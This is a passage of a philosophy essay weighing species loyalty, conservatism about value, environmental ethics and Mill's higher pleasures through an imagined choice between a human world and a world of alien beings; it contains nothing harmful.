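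Special ties can add to the reasons not to harm someone, since a parent who kills his own child also breaks a special obligation. But they don't make killing a stranger any less wrong. Similarly, loyalty might make it *worse* to kill a human without making it any more acceptable to kill a pig. Someone who thinks that killing a pig matters little must believe that its life has a weak claim on everyone, including the Martian. That belief is about the pig's moral status or how much it loses by dying, and it doesn't depend on partiality.

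McMahan's other objection is that how much partiality a relation allows depends on how important the relation is. Parenthood is among the most important relations, and shared citizenship matters much less. If two strangers need help, McMahan thinks an individual has no significantly stronger reason to help the one who shares her nationality. Williams never asks where species belongs on this scale. McMahan puts it next to race, at the opposite end from parenthood.

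This objection is less secure, because McMahan says that species "clearly" belongs there but doesn't argue for it. Species and race are similar in that both are large groups that people are born into, and most members never meet. But humans can usually learn each other's languages, fall in love and raise children together, whatever their race. We might be unable to do any of this with a being from Strange. A defender of Garden could say that this difference is why species matters and race doesn't.

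This defence values what people can share, but species is only a rough guide to that. The artificial man can fall in love and learn Portuguese, and perhaps a sociable Martian could too. Being able to befriend someone is also different from being their friend. A woman could have become friends with almost any stranger on a train, but she doesn't owe them all what she owes her friends. So even if McMahan is wrong to put species right next to race, species seems much closer to race than to parenthood.

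### How much the weight *w* can justify

If human welfare is given a weight *w*, Garden's weighted total is 500*w* billion units. Garden has a higher total than Strange at 60 only if *w* is above 1.2, and than Strange at 500 only if *w* is above 10.

Weights like 1.2 are easier to judge when turned into choices about whom to rescue. Suppose humans and beings from Strange are trapped in a fire, and each has as much to lose as any other. Someone who gives humans a weight of 1.2 would be indifferent between saving five humans and six of the others. With a weight of 10, she would be indifferent between saving one human and ten of the others.

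A mother might well save her son rather than ten strangers, and many people would forgive her. Letting ten strangers die to save an eleventh because he belongs to your group is much harder to defend. If McMahan is right that nationality makes no significant difference to an individual's reasons, and that species is no more important, then *w* should be very close to 1 and Strange is the better choice even at 60. Someone who thinks he underrates the species tie might reasonably set *w* as high as 1.3 and choose Garden over Strange at 60. To choose Garden over Strange at 500, she would have to treat strangers roughly as parents treat their children.

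The weight has even less basis when neither world exists yet, because nobody in an uncreated Garden needs rescuing. She would have to care whether humans exist at all, and none of the accounts of friendship explains why she should.

Now suppose that Strange already exists at 60, and that humans can make room for Garden only by killing everyone in Strange. No value of *w* permits this, even though the weighted gain of 500*w* billion exceeds the loss of 600 billion whenever *w* is above 1.2. Similarly, a father who gives his daughter's welfare a weight of 6 may rescue her from a fire rather than five strangers, but if she needs a heart, he may not kill even one stranger to get it, and this would still be true if the weight were 1,000. The weight measures how much more reason he has to help his daughter, and his greater love for her doesn't weaken a stranger's claim not to be killed.

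Some philosophers think that the claim not to be killed can be overridden when enough is at stake. Qi agrees that we may sometimes violate people's claims to prevent a catastrophe, as when we quarantine someone with a deadly disease, but he insists that we count everyone affected without favouring our own. That sets *w* at 1, so destroying Strange to create Garden would be a net loss whether Strange is at 60 or 500. If Strange were at 40, Garden would be ahead by 100 billion. But anyone who thought this justified the killing would also have to let the beings of Strange at 60 destroy Garden.

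This argument depends on a moral distinction between killing people and failing to save them, which strict consequentialists reject. They usually reject *w* as well, so they would not use it as an excuse. Someone who accepted *w* but rejected the distinction would have to allow the father to take the stranger's heart.

### Sterba's principles and Steverson's reply

Loyalty to humans may still affect what people can do when their own survival is in danger. Sterba (1994), in *Reconciling Anthropocentric and Nonanthropocentric Environmental Ethics*, tries to draw a line that everyone could accept, whether they think humans are superior to other species or merely equal to them. He proposes these principles:

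- **Human Defence.** People may defend themselves and other humans against harmful aggression, even if they have to kill or harm animals or plants.
- **Human Preservation.** People may do what is necessary to meet basic human needs, even if this means aggressing against the basic needs of animals or plants.
- **Disproportionality.** People may not aggress against the basic needs of animals or plants to meet nonbasic or luxury needs.

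Human Defence hardly involves partiality, because we have the same right to defend ourselves against other humans. It also doesn't require us to think badly of the attacker. Sterba discusses the creatures in the film *Alien*, which develop inside a living host, feeding on it, and then burst out of its chest. He thinks we could grant that they have value for their own sake and still kill them when they attack.

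Human Preservation is different because it allows humans to do to other species what they may not do to each other. A hungry man may feed his own family rather than a hungry stranger, but he generally may not take the stranger's food. The closest thing to an exception Sterba finds is a struggle for the last place in a lifeboat. He gives two reasons for allowing humans to do more to animals. Members of other species don't sacrifice their basic needs for us, so we needn't sacrifice ours for them. And if we consistently gave way to them, we would soon die out, which morality surely doesn't require.

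Steverson (1996), in *On the Reconciliation of Anthropocentric and Nonanthropocentric Environmental Ethics*, replies to Sterba that a person who believes in the equality of species could just as well adopt a Principle of *Nonhuman* Preservation and put the basic needs of animals first. Steverson argues that Sterba has shown at most that humans are permitted to save themselves, not that they ought to. If two equal species can't both survive, a coin toss would be as fair as anything else. Steverson also rejects the appeal to reciprocity. Parents have obligations to children who can't yet reciprocate, and animals are not moral agents, so their failure to make sacrifices for us doesn't release us from our obligations to them.

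Steverson is right about reciprocity, but a defender of partiality may want to claim only that partiality is permitted. Most people think a man may save his own life rather than a stranger's, without being required to do so or to give the stranger an equal chance.

The beings of Strange are a better test of Sterba's argument than animals, because they might be capable of reciprocity. If they were willing to go hungry for our sake, his argument would no longer excuse us from doing the same for them. And if they are moral agents with standing equal to ours, the rules that hold among humans should apply to them. The people of Garden could then fight off an invasion from Strange and keep their own food in a famine, but they could not raid Strange for more.

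Steverson objects to Disproportionality from the opposite direction, arguing that someone who thinks humans are more valuable might say that a small luxury for a great many humans outweighs the basic needs of a few animals. Sterba had tried to block this argument by comparing human superiority to winning a race. The winner has more merit than the other runners, but that doesn't entitle her to take what they need to live. Steverson's position is consistent, but Sterba's argument is stronger, since a brilliant surgeon may deserve more honour than her neighbour and still have no right to his dinner.

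### Which choices reveal a prejudice

In *Non-Anthropocentrism*, published in *Environmental Values*, Lynch and Wells (1998) discuss a much simpler case. You are walking along a jungle trail at dusk when you round a bend and see a large animal savaging a human being. You have a gun and are an excellent shot, so you kill the animal.

If you shot an animal to save a person it was attacking, hardly anyone would blame you. You might regret the animal's death, but you would have no reason for remorse. Lynch and Wells think this is a serious problem for environmental philosophers who hold that all living things have equal worth. If the animal is rare and humans are numerous, such a philosopher might have to let it kill the person, or even shoot the person. If he compares the richness of their experience instead, he may have to let a clever wolf kill a disabled person. Lynch and Wells think the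 only acceptable reason for shooting the animal is that the victim is a human being, and that anyone who needs a further reason has had what Williams called "one thought too many".

Lynch and Wells compare this to a man who helps his sister after she has done something wrong. When people ask him why, he says "She is my sister!", and it would be perverse to demand that he name a valuable quality that sisters have. They are right that explanations have to stop somewhere, but the man grew up with his sister and has never met the person on the trail.

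Another problem is that Lynch and Wells say in a note that what matters morally is the sister's own humanity, rather than the fact that she is *his* sister. If the humanity of the person on the trail is also why we should save them, then a Martian with a gun should shoot the animal too. Lynch and Wells would then be defending a special status for humans, and the comparison with family loyalty would be misleading.

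Eckersley (1998), in *Beyond Human Racism*, agrees that you should shoot the animal, but she argues that our choices in an emergency show whom we are most attached to, not whom we are prejudiced against. A man who rescues his best friend before a woman he doesn't know isn't necessarily a sexist, and may even campaign against sex discrimination. People show prejudice when they have the time and alternatives to meet the needs of both sides but refuse to. A society that fells an old forest for woodchips it could get elsewhere shows this kind of prejudice, which Eckersley calls "human racism", but a poor family that clears wild land because it would otherwise starve does not.

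She also recommends ranking needs instead of beings. An environmentalist can put an endangered animal's survival ahead of somebody's recreation because survival is more urgent, without thinking that the animal is worth more than the person. This works well for forests and woodchips, but it can't settle what to do on the trail, where both needs are vital. Eckersley says that humans are entitled to meet their own vital needs, as other creatures are. That would explain why the victim may fight back, but not why you should take the victim's side, since your own needs aren't in danger. To explain that, she has to fall back on our attachment to our own kind.

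Eckersley's test is useful for Garden and Strange, because choosing which world to create isn't an emergency. Suppose the chooser, who so far could have only one world, can now have both, each with its full 10 billion inhabitants, if everyone's welfare is 45 instead of 50. Garden alone is worth 500*w* billion to her, while the two worlds together are worth 450*w* + 450 billion. She should refuse only if 50*w* is greater than 450, that is, if her weight is above 9. If she says her weight is 1.3 and still refuses, then besides any loyalty to humans, she either cares about something other than welfare or would rather the beings of Strange did not exist.

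## Attachment to the natural world and to existing ways of life

Loyalty to our species is mostly loyalty to strangers, so it is a weak reason for preferring Garden. But people are also attached to things such as a language, an old school or a stretch of coast, and many would refuse to swap these for something slightly better. If developers offered to replace a village's plain old church with a handsome new one, some villagers would object, including a few who never go to church.

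### Cohen's conservatism

G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, thought that such people are often right, and he called their attitude conservative. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could take its place. Suppose a museum could melt down a fine bronze statue and use the metal to cast a slightly better one. Cohen thinks that a curator who did this happily would be mistreating the first statue. His argument goes roughly like this:

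1. Some things are valuable for their own sake, and not only for what they lead to.
2. A person who would trade such a thing for any slightly better substitute cares only about the amount of value, and treats the thing as a mere container for it.
3. It is a mistake to treat something that is valuable for its own sake as a mere container.
4. Therefore, we have a reason to keep such a thing even when we could replace it with something somewhat better.

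Other reasons can outweigh this one. Bader (2013) expresses the bias as a formula in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay. Let *x* be the value of what exists, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight the existing thing gets for being the particular thing it is. We should replace it only if *y* − *x* is greater than Δ(*x*). If Garden exists and contains 500 billion units of welfare, the bias justifies keeping it rather than replacing it with Strange at 60 only if Δ(*x*) is at least 100 billion. For Strange at 500, Δ(*x*) would have to be at least 4,500 billion, or nine times all the welfare in Garden. Bader points out that Cohen never explains how to determine the size of the bias.

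Destroying Garden would kill 10 billion people, and we don't need Cohen's argument to see that this is wrong. His argument matters more when the replacement is gradual and kills nobody. Suppose the people of Garden live out their lives, but choose to have children whose brains are a little more like those of Strange. After several generations, average welfare has risen from 50 to 60, and nobody enjoys music or understands a joke. Cohen would say that something worth keeping has been lost. As Bader notes, his reason can require people to step in and preserve a thing, which a rule against destroying things would not.

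### *David* and the wedding dress

Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing something for more than the value it contains. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) gives an example of each.

Particular valuing means valuing something as the particular valuable thing it is, regardless of our own connection to it. Imagine that Michelangelo could have destroyed his finished *David* and used its rare material to carve an even more beautiful *Eve*. Someone who values *David* in this way would want him to leave it alone.

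Personal valuing is valuing something because of its relation to oneself. A woman may keep her wedding dress for fifty years, although she could buy a prettier one and nobody else would want hers.

Cohen thought we have both kinds of reason to preserve human beings as they are. One reason is that they are creatures with a certain form of value, and the other is that "they are us". He would not even have wanted to remove all our bad features, because he suspected that faults such as envy are part of the package we cherish.

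The intelligent Martian could share the first reason but not the second. Cohen therefore offers a reason to preserve humanity that everyone shares, which loyalty to the species can't provide.

That reason may not be strong, though. Pugh and colleagues change their example so that Michelangelo has enough material for both statues. He finishes *Eve* and immediately thinks of a better statue, which he could make only by destroying her. Losing *Eve* at this point seems much less bad than losing *David*, even though *Eve* also exists and is more beautiful. Pugh and colleagues conclude that we mind losing *David* mostly because of its long history with us, which the newly finished *Eve* lacks.

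*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as valuable for its own sake. A consequentialist who did this could count Garden's history in its favour, but she would also have to count Strange's history if its beings had been making whatever they make for a million years.

Another problem is what exactly we should preserve. The humans who exist now will die, and future humans don't exist yet, so Cohen's argument requires humanity itself to be an existing thing. His favourite example, All Souls College in Oxford, suggests how it could be one. The college has outlived all its early members, and Cohen wanted it to remain *what* it is, though not exactly *as* it is. Pugh and colleagues observe that the college has gained plumbing and electricity without becoming something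 else, whereas a glass tower in the middle of the quad would be a rude intervention.

They think that some enhancements are like the plumbing. A drug that prevented hearing and memory loss in old age would preserve things we value. Humans have also become less violent over the centuries, and nobody laments it. The great-grandmother who wants her descendants to take up every available alteration could therefore accept much of what Cohen says, but Cohen doesn't say at what point the alterations would stop being like the plumbing.

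### Wanting what we value to last

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler defends a similar conservatism based on what it is to value something. He thinks that valuing something includes seeing reasons to look after it and keep it going, and that these reasons are genuine if the thing is worth valuing. If a woman claimed to value her friendships and her choir but saw no reason for any of them to continue, we would doubt that she valued them at all.

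In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) explains why this view favours things that already exist. For Scheffler, valuing involves attachment, attachment requires acquaintance, and we can be acquainted only with what exists. The choir's members may come to love a new choir just as much, but they can't love it before it exists.

This fits the people of Garden very well. None of them can be attached to the experiences of Strange, however good these are, so their lack of attachment is no evidence that the experiences are worse. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, also bases conservatism on attachment, but thinks that people become attached even to things of fairly neutral value. He favours what someone is attached to because severing attachments is painful.

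On Scheffler's view, people also have different reasons, because he doesn't think everyone has to care about every valuable thing. A city dweller who has never cared about wetlands has no reason of this kind to preserve them, but her neighbour who watches birds there every weekend does.

Wanting something to last also doesn't mean wanting it to last forever. Nebel mentions chalk drawings on a footpath, which we may value partly because the rain will wash them away. Similarly, a person might value humanity and hope it lasts a long time without thinking that it must never give way to anything else.

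Nebel thinks pleasures are a problem for Cohen. A pleasant sensation exists and is valuable for its own sake, so Cohen's principle gives us a reason to preserve it. But nobody having a back rub minds if it starts to feel better. Scheffler can say that we aren't attached to the particular sensation we're having, although we may be attached to *kinds* of pleasure. Nebel thinks it would be regrettable in itself if people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure but got more pleasure from intellectual pursuits. He finds it reasonable to hope that people will go on feeling the kinds of pleasure we can feel, even if they could feel better overall without them.

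The music teacher wants something close to this. He has heard singing and loves it, and he hopes there will be more of it, whether or not he knows the singers. He isn't trying to preserve any particular performance.

### The reversal test

A sceptic may suspect that this attachment is just a familiar mistake. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel 2015) describes experiments in which people choose an option more often when the experimenters present it as the status quo. For example, people choosing the colour of a new car tend to prefer whichever colour the experimenters arbitrarily made the status quo. The paper defines status quo bias as a tendency to prefer some state of affairs because it is the status quo. This definition leaves open whether the tendency is ever rational.

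In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for the irrational kind. They had in mind people who oppose technologies that would make humans more intelligent. The reversal test goes like this:

1. Ask the opponent whether it would be bad to increase human intelligence. She says yes.
2. Ask her whether it would be bad to decrease it. She almost certainly says yes again.
3. Point out that she must then think the present level is a local optimum, meaning that it is better than the levels just above and just below it.
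4. Ask her why. LessWrong's *Reversal Test*, an entry on a discussion site, quotes Bostrom and Ord's reason for putting the burden of proof on her. Only a tiny share of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be surprising if we happened to be at one.
5. If she can't give a good reason, we should suspect that she prefers the present level because it is the present level.

Many people can give a good reason for keeping what they have. Nebel thinks the United States might be better off with the metric system, but switching would be so expensive that it may not be worth it. Someone may also prefer a computer she knows and likes to one that might be worse.

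The test is harder for the music teacher. Suppose he objects to a safe, cheap drug that would let people hear two octaves higher, because music would change beyond recognition. He would also object to a drug that took away the top two octaves, so he has to explain why the present range of human hearing is exactly right.

Cohen thought that the test didn't apply to him. According to Nebel, he pointed to a paragraph in which Bostrom and Ord say that they are discussing beliefs about how good consequences are. Cohen's claim was about how we should treat valuable things, and he didn't think that this depends only on consequences. Nebel rejects this reply because someone who thinks that we have a reason to preserve a statue can also think that the outcome is in one way better if we do.

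Nebel argues that a conservative can often pass the test. Raising or lowering human intelligence would damage something valuable that already exists, such as our present way of life. She can therefore oppose both changes without believing that our current level happens to be the best one, because she would have had the same reason to preserve a different level if humans had started there. Nebel considers this only a partial defence, since the benefits of greater intelligence may still outweigh the loss.

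He compares the conservative to Job in the Bible. God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, and later gives Job ten more children and twice as many animals. Job still has reason to wish he had kept his first family, and nobody would accuse him of status quo bias for this.

This shows that preferring what exists can be rational, but Job loved his children, and the people in the experiment had no such reason to love a colour of car. A defender of Garden has to show that she has reason to love what she wants to keep, as Job did. She also has to stop claiming that human hearing is better than the alternatives. If the music teacher uses Nebel's defence, he must admit that he would have defended a range two octaves higher if humans had started with it.

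Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, in which a pollutant is about to lower everyone's intelligence and doctors raise it by the same amount to compensate. Years later the pollutant clears, and intelligence will rise above its old level unless somebody acts to hold it down. Few people would want to hold it down, which suggests that they never thought a higher level would be worse. A consistent follower of Cohen would see some reason to hold it down, because his principle can require people to act to preserve what exists. Someone who sees no reason to do so was therefore not relying on that principle.

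Both tests work best for a quantity that we can increase or decrease, like intelligence or the range of hearing. Replacing music with experiences that no human can imagine is a change of kind, and it isn't clear what the opposite change would be.

### What conservatism leaves undecided

Cohen's principle applies to valuable things that exist. Bader notes that Cohen includes future things, but only those that will exist whatever we choose. When we choose which of two worlds to create, neither world qualifies.

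The ninety-year-old with the deciding vote may still be able to use the principle. If Garden would carry on the songs and languages that humans have now, a vote for Garden helps to preserve them. But suppose Garden would be on a distant planet, with people who had never heard of Earth and had invented all their own music. She would then have nothing to preserve, and Cohen would give her no reason to prefer Garden even if both worlds were at 50.

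The principle also protects Strange if Strange already exists. Suppose, for illustration, that Δ(*x*) is a quarter of a thing's value. At 45, Strange's 450 billion units of welfare then count as 562.5 billion. Garden at 50 would be better by 50 billion, but we should not replace Strange with it. The beings of Strange could make this argument, and a human who accepts Cohen's particular valuing would have to agree with them.

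Bader raises a further difficulty. It seems that we should dread some changes beforehand and be glad of them afterwards. In the same example, if Garden exists, its 500 billion units count as 625 billion, so we should keep it rather than replace it with Strange at 60, which has 600 billion. But if somebody replaces it anyway, Strange then exists and counts as 750 billion, which is more than the 625 billion that Garden counted as.

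Bader suggests that existing things have a status we should respect, rather than extra value. This avoids the problem, because we no longer add anything to either total. But Strange would have the same status once it existed, so this version doesn't favour humans either.

### The last man

The conservationist can use Cohen's principle to defend an old forest if the forest is valuable for its own sake. Critics may doubt that it is and suspect that she values it because people enjoy walking in it, breathe its oxygen or will want it later.

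In 1973, Richard Routley described a case in which none of these benefits remain. The last man to survive the collapse of the world system sets about eliminating every living thing, animal or plant, as far as he can. He may do it painlessly, "as at the best abattoirs". No human will ever miss what he destroys, but most readers feel that he does something wrong.

In *The Last Man*, Lamb (2018) examines what Routley's last man case shows. Routley aimed it at a principle he thought was central to Western ethics, that people may do what they like if they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm. The last man satisfies this principle if "others" means other humans, or if only suffering counts as harm. If he still acts wrongly, the principle is false.

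Lamb thinks the case shows little more than this. It doesn't prove that trees have rights, or even that living things have intrinsic value. It does rule out the explanation that the last man destroys something useful to present or future humans, since there will be none. Routley tentatively suggested forbidding acts that would harm others if they were there, but he wasn't satisfied with it.

In 1903, Moore asked readers to compare two worlds that nobody would ever see. One contains the most beautiful mountains, rivers and sunsets imaginable, and the other is a heap of filth. Moore thought it would be better for the beautiful world to exist. He later changed his mind and decided that nothing could be good unless it involved some experience.

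One can also resist Routley's conclusion. Altshuler, in *The Value of Nonhuman Nature*, reports that many of his students don't think the last man does anything wrong in most versions of the case. Those who think he does may be unable to forget about future generations, even though Routley tells them to. They may also be reacting to ugliness, as they might if the last man slashed Picasso's *Guernica*.

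Another problem for the conservationist is that Routley's last man kills animals as well as plants, and a deer that dies painlessly still loses the rest of its life. To find out whether a forest matters apart from the creatures in it, we should imagine a planet where only plants are left. Burning the last forest there still seems wrong, or at least a terrible waste, but less wrong than shooting the last deer.

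### Duties that concern the forest

Many philosophers accept that the last man acts wrongly but deny that he wrongs the forest. They distinguish duties *to* something from duties *concerning* it. Lamb quotes H. J. McCloskey, who thought that the last person in the universe might have a duty to preserve a great painting, but that the duty would not be owed to the painting.

This distinction helps the conservationist, who no longer has to say that trees have rights. But it doesn't explain where the last man's duty comes from, since there is nobody left for him to owe it to.

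Kant's explanation was that cruelty, or blindness to beauty, makes us more likely to treat other people badly. That is a reason to stop a boy from torturing frogs, but it doesn't apply to the last man, who has nobody left to treat badly. Some recent philosophers say instead that callousness towards nature is a vice in itself. Altshuler replies that virtues are supposed to make a person's life go better, and it is hard to see how caring about Brazil's rainforests does this for someone in a city. It may just give her more to worry about. He proposes that we have direct obligations only to human beings, but an indirect obligation to *experience* nature as obligating us. This would explain why the last man's behaviour looks so bad. But it is odd to persuade people that they have no direct obligation to a forest and then ask them to keep feeling that they do.

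In *Must a Concern for the Environment Be Centred on Human Beings?*, Williams thinks that the concern has to be human in one way, because humans are asking what to do and the answer has to make sense to them. It doesn't follow that the concern is only for human benefit, and the Routleys made the same point about human valuers. Williams traces part of this concern to what he calls Promethean fear, a fear of taking our relations with nature too lightly, and the last man clearly lacks this fear.

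Williams also describes a paradox in conservation. People value wilderness partly because it is outside human control, but a wilderness that survives only because humans decided to fence it off is under their control. Garden's forests are probably like this, since 10 billion people could easily cut them down.

Environmental philosophers disagree about whether nature's value depends on humans. *Anthropocentrism and Nature* (Burchett 2014) contrasts J. Baird Callicott, who thought that nature's intrinsic value ultimately depends on human valuers, with Holmes Rolston, who thinks that humans discover this value rather than create it. Callicott later added that other vertebrates can value things too. A conservationist can agree with either philosopher. Even if value depends on valuers, she can now value a forest that will stand after everyone is dead, just as a man can want his grandchildren to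 be happy after his death.

The last man case supports her claim that a forest can matter when no human benefits from it. But we can learn very little from the case about how much the forest matters, because the last man gains almost nothing by burning it. A person might be sure that he should not burn it and still have no idea whether Garden's forests are worth the 100 billion units of welfare that separate Garden from Strange at 60.

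### Forests that feel nothing and animals that suffer

Critics can object that someone who puts a forest first neglects creatures that can suffer. Suppose the beings of Strange have a painful disease that has reduced their welfare to −10, and the only cure comes from the bark of trees on a planet with no animals. If the conservationist won't let anyone fell the trees, 10 billion beings will go on living lives that are bad for them, and it would be hard to explain to them why the trees matter more.

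Real conservation also involves choices like this. To save native plants and giant tortoises, conservationists on the Galápagos Islands killed more than a hundred thousand goats, which people had brought there. They may have been right, but they killed animals that can suffer partly to protect plants, which, as far as we know, can't.

The conservationist might reply that protecting forests also protects the animals in them, but many wild animals, in forests and elsewhere, have short and unpleasant lives. A female cod, for example, can lay millions of eggs in a season. If the population stays the same size, on average only two of all the offspring she ever has will survive to breed. Most of the others starve or get eaten, usually very young. We don't know whether such young fish can feel anything, but if they can, almost all they experience may be the suffering of starving or being eaten.

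Researchers disagree about whether wild animals experience more suffering than enjoyment. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that they probably do, but in 2019 he and Zach Groff reported a mistake in the argument and withdrew that conclusion.

The answer could easily change the ranking of Garden and Strange. So far Garden's total has included only its human inhabitants. Suppose its forests also contain a trillion small animals, each with a welfare of −0.2. They would reduce Garden's total by 200 billion units to 300 billion, and Strange would then be better even at 50. If each animal's welfare were 0.2 instead, Garden would have 700 billion and would be better than Strange at 60. The conservationist may care about the forest whatever the animals feel, but anyone who also cares about welfare needs to know which figure is more accurate.

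If suffering in the wild is bad, we seem to have some reason to prevent it. A lion does nothing wrong when it kills a zebra, but the zebra's pain is no less bad than if a hunter had caused it. Should humans then try to stop predation?

Williams's view is that our question about other animals is how *we* should treat them. This counts against rearranging nature so that nothing ever gets eaten, since what a lion does to a zebra is not something we do. Such a rearrangement would also be an extreme way of taking our relations with nature too lightly.

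McMahan, his former student, takes the opposite view in a 2010 newspaper essay called *The Meat Eaters*. He argues that we would have a reason to gradually bring about the extinction of predators if we could do it without causing more harm than we prevented. He admits that we know far too little to try it now. If wolves disappeared, for example, deer might multiply until they starved.

McMahan has the better argument about whether we have a reason to prevent wild animals' suffering. How we treat animals includes whether we help them. A walker who sees a dog drowning in a canal can't excuse himself by saying that he didn't push it in. Williams's fear of meddling is a good reason for caution when we don't understand what we are meddling with, but it would lose much of its force if we learned to prevent some of the suffering safely. Vaccinating wild animals against a painful disease, for instance,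 seems a kindness rather than an outrage against nature.

Cohen's conservatism doesn't settle the matter, because it protects things of value, and Bader complains that Cohen never says what to do about existing things that are bad. Someone could extend Cohen's remarks about envy and claim that predation is part of what makes wild nature worth cherishing. But a person who decides to keep his own envy has to live with it himself, whereas it is the zebra that suffers if we decide to keep predation.

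## Judging experiences that no human has had

The ranking of Garden and Strange can depend on whether a small animal, such as a newly hatched cod, has a welfare of 0.2 or −0.2, and no human has experienced such an animal's life. The same problem applies to the whole population of Strange. Without the stipulated figures, someone choosing between the worlds would have to work out how good life in Strange is.

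### The donkey and the talking pig

In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that pleasures differ in kind because activities do. The pleasure of doing geometry makes people better at it, but the pleasure of one activity can interfere with another, as when flute-lovers overhear a flute and can no longer follow a conversation. He thought that each kind of animal has its own characteristic activity and so its own proper pleasure. He quoted Heraclitus's remark that donkeys would choose sweepings over gold, and explained that donkeys find food more pleasant than gold.

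The donkey isn't making a mistake about gold. Similarly, if a human encountered what delights the beings of Strange and felt nothing, we would learn something about humans but very little about Strange.

Aristotle ranked the pleasures of thought above those of the senses, and sight above touch. When people disagree about what is pleasant, he trusted the good person's judgment, as we trust a healthy person over a feverish one about whether food is sweet. This may help with disagreements among humans. But to apply it to Strange, we would have to treat its beings like feverish humans, and Aristotle's own account of proper pleasures counts against that. Lockwood's *The Politics of Non-Human Animal Pleasure in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics* describes a related tension between Aristotle's zoology, which treats humans and other animals as continuous, and his ethics, which seems to treat them as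 different in kind, in a way that favours humans.

About four centuries later, Plutarch wrote a comic dialogue about someone who could claim to know two kinds of life. The sorceress Circe has turned men into animals, and Odysseus asks her to restore the Greeks among them. She tells him to ask them first, and gives a pig called Gryllus, or Grunter, the ability to speak. Gryllus refuses to change back. He says he has tried both lives and prefers the pig's, and he compares Odysseus to a child afraid of the doctor's medicine.

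Gryllus also gets Odysseus to admit that the land of the Cyclopes, which produces crops without ploughing, is better than rocky Ithaca, which yields very little for a great deal of work. Odysseus still loves Ithaca more. Someone could just as consistently love Garden more than Strange, but she would then be expressing loyalty to Garden while conceding that Strange is better.

Odysseus suspects that Circe's potion has damaged Gryllus's mind, or that Gryllus was always a swine. It is hard to see how Gryllus could prove otherwise. He also may not speak for pigs, since Circe had to give him the ability to argue. Anyone who compares two kinds of life has to use some mind to do it, and that mind may suit one life better than the other.

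### Mill's judges

John Stuart Mill, in *A Pig, a Fool, and Socrates*, an extract from his book *Utilitarianism*, thought that such comparisons were possible. Critics had called utilitarianism a doctrine fit for pigs because it makes pleasure the goal of life. Mill replied that some pleasures are better in kind than others, and he proposed a way to find out which:

1. Find people who have experienced both pleasures and are equally able to enjoy them.
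2. Ask which they prefer, apart from any feeling that they ought to prefer it.
3. If all or almost all of them choose the same one, that pleasure is the more valuable.
4. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, even knowing that it brings more discontent, it is superior in quality.

If the judges disagree, the majority decides. Mill thought that people who know both ways of living clearly prefer the one that uses their higher faculties. Hardly anyone would agree to become a pig in return for every pleasure a pig can have. The pig might disagree, but Mill says it knows only its own side of the question.

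Crisp (1997), in a guide to Mill's book, points out that the judges' preference is evidence that a pleasure is better, not what makes it better, and that they can be wrong. They also need to have enjoyed both pleasures properly. A man who likes reading Hegel only because it reminds him of a beautiful lecturer isn't a competent judge of philosophy.

Crisp admits that nobody can meet Mill's requirement of having experienced both sides when comparing a whole human life with a pig's, because each of us has only one life. He suggests reading Mill charitably, because humans eat, drink, sleep and play as pigs do, and so know more about a pig's life than a pig knows about ours. This is reasonable for pigs, but it doesn't help with Strange, whose pleasures have no human counterpart. We know only our own side of that comparison, as Mill said of the pig, and the beings of Strange are in the same position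 when they think about music. Mill says that only judges who know both pleasures can decide between them, even on which is more intense, so his test can't settle this case. If Crisp is right that the judges only provide evidence, there may still be a fact about which life is better, but Mill has left us no way to discover it.

Perhaps surgeons could create a judge by giving a singer the mind of a being from Strange for ten years and then restoring her own. But Mill himself provides a reason to doubt her testimony. He compared the capacity for the nobler feelings to a tender plant, and thought that people who choose lower pleasures have usually lost the ability to enjoy higher ones. The singer might have been unable to enjoy music while she had the other mind. Afterwards she might be unable to remember what she had enjoyed instead, and recall only that she had begged the surgeons not to change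 her back.

Her begging would be some evidence, but Gryllus refused to change back too. We could learn more if a hundred humans tried the minds of Strange and a hundred beings from Strange tried ours. If everyone wanted to keep whichever mind they had at the time, this would show only how attached minds are to themselves. But if nearly everyone in both groups preferred life with the minds of Strange, whichever mind they had when we asked, their preference would be much harder to dismiss.

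### Haydn and the oyster

Mill's step about "any amount" is meant to solve a problem for Jeremy Bentham's simpler view that a pleasure's value depends only on how long and how intense it is. Crisp illustrates the problem with a soul in heaven waiting for a life on Earth. An angel offers it the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster, which will feel only mild pleasure, like someone floating very drunk in a warm bath. The soul asks to be Haydn. The angel replies that Haydn will die at seventy-seven, but the oyster can live as long as the soul likes.

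Suppose Haydn gets 1,000 units of welfare a year and the oyster, which never gets bored, gets 1. Over his 77 years Haydn gets 77,000 units, and the oyster overtakes him after 77,000 years. On Bentham's view, the soul should then choose the oyster. *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, a blog post subtitled "Be An Eternal Oyster", accepts this, but many people think that no length of time could make the oyster's life better than Haydn's.

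Mill can agree with them by saying that there is a discontinuity in value, so that no amount of the oyster's pleasure is as valuable as some limited amount of Haydn's. Crisp accepts that there are discontinuities but finds them puzzling. If we arranged pleasures from the most bodily to the most intellectual, with only a small difference between neighbours, one of those small differences would have to matter infinitely. He also thinks Mill goes too far by putting higher pleasures first in every choice. It seems rational to give up one Jane Austen novel for a huge variety of lower pleasures, provided one can still read her other novels.

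Quality could also matter without any discontinuity. A year of Haydn's life might be many thousand times as good as a year of the oyster's, but a long enough oyster life would then still be better overall than Haydn's.

A defender of Garden might hope that human pleasures are superior to those of Strange in the way that Haydn's are superior to the oyster's. No quantity of Strange's welfare could then outweigh ours, so it would make no difference whether Strange was at 60 or 500. But she has no judge who has experienced both kinds of pleasure, and the comparison could just as easily go the other way. The beings of Strange may rank a symphony as low as we rank the oyster's pleasures. If they were right, no number of Gardens would be as good as a single Strange. It is therefore risky for her to appeal to discontinuity unless she has some reason to think that human pleasures are the superior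 ones.

### What Nagel's bat leaves unknown

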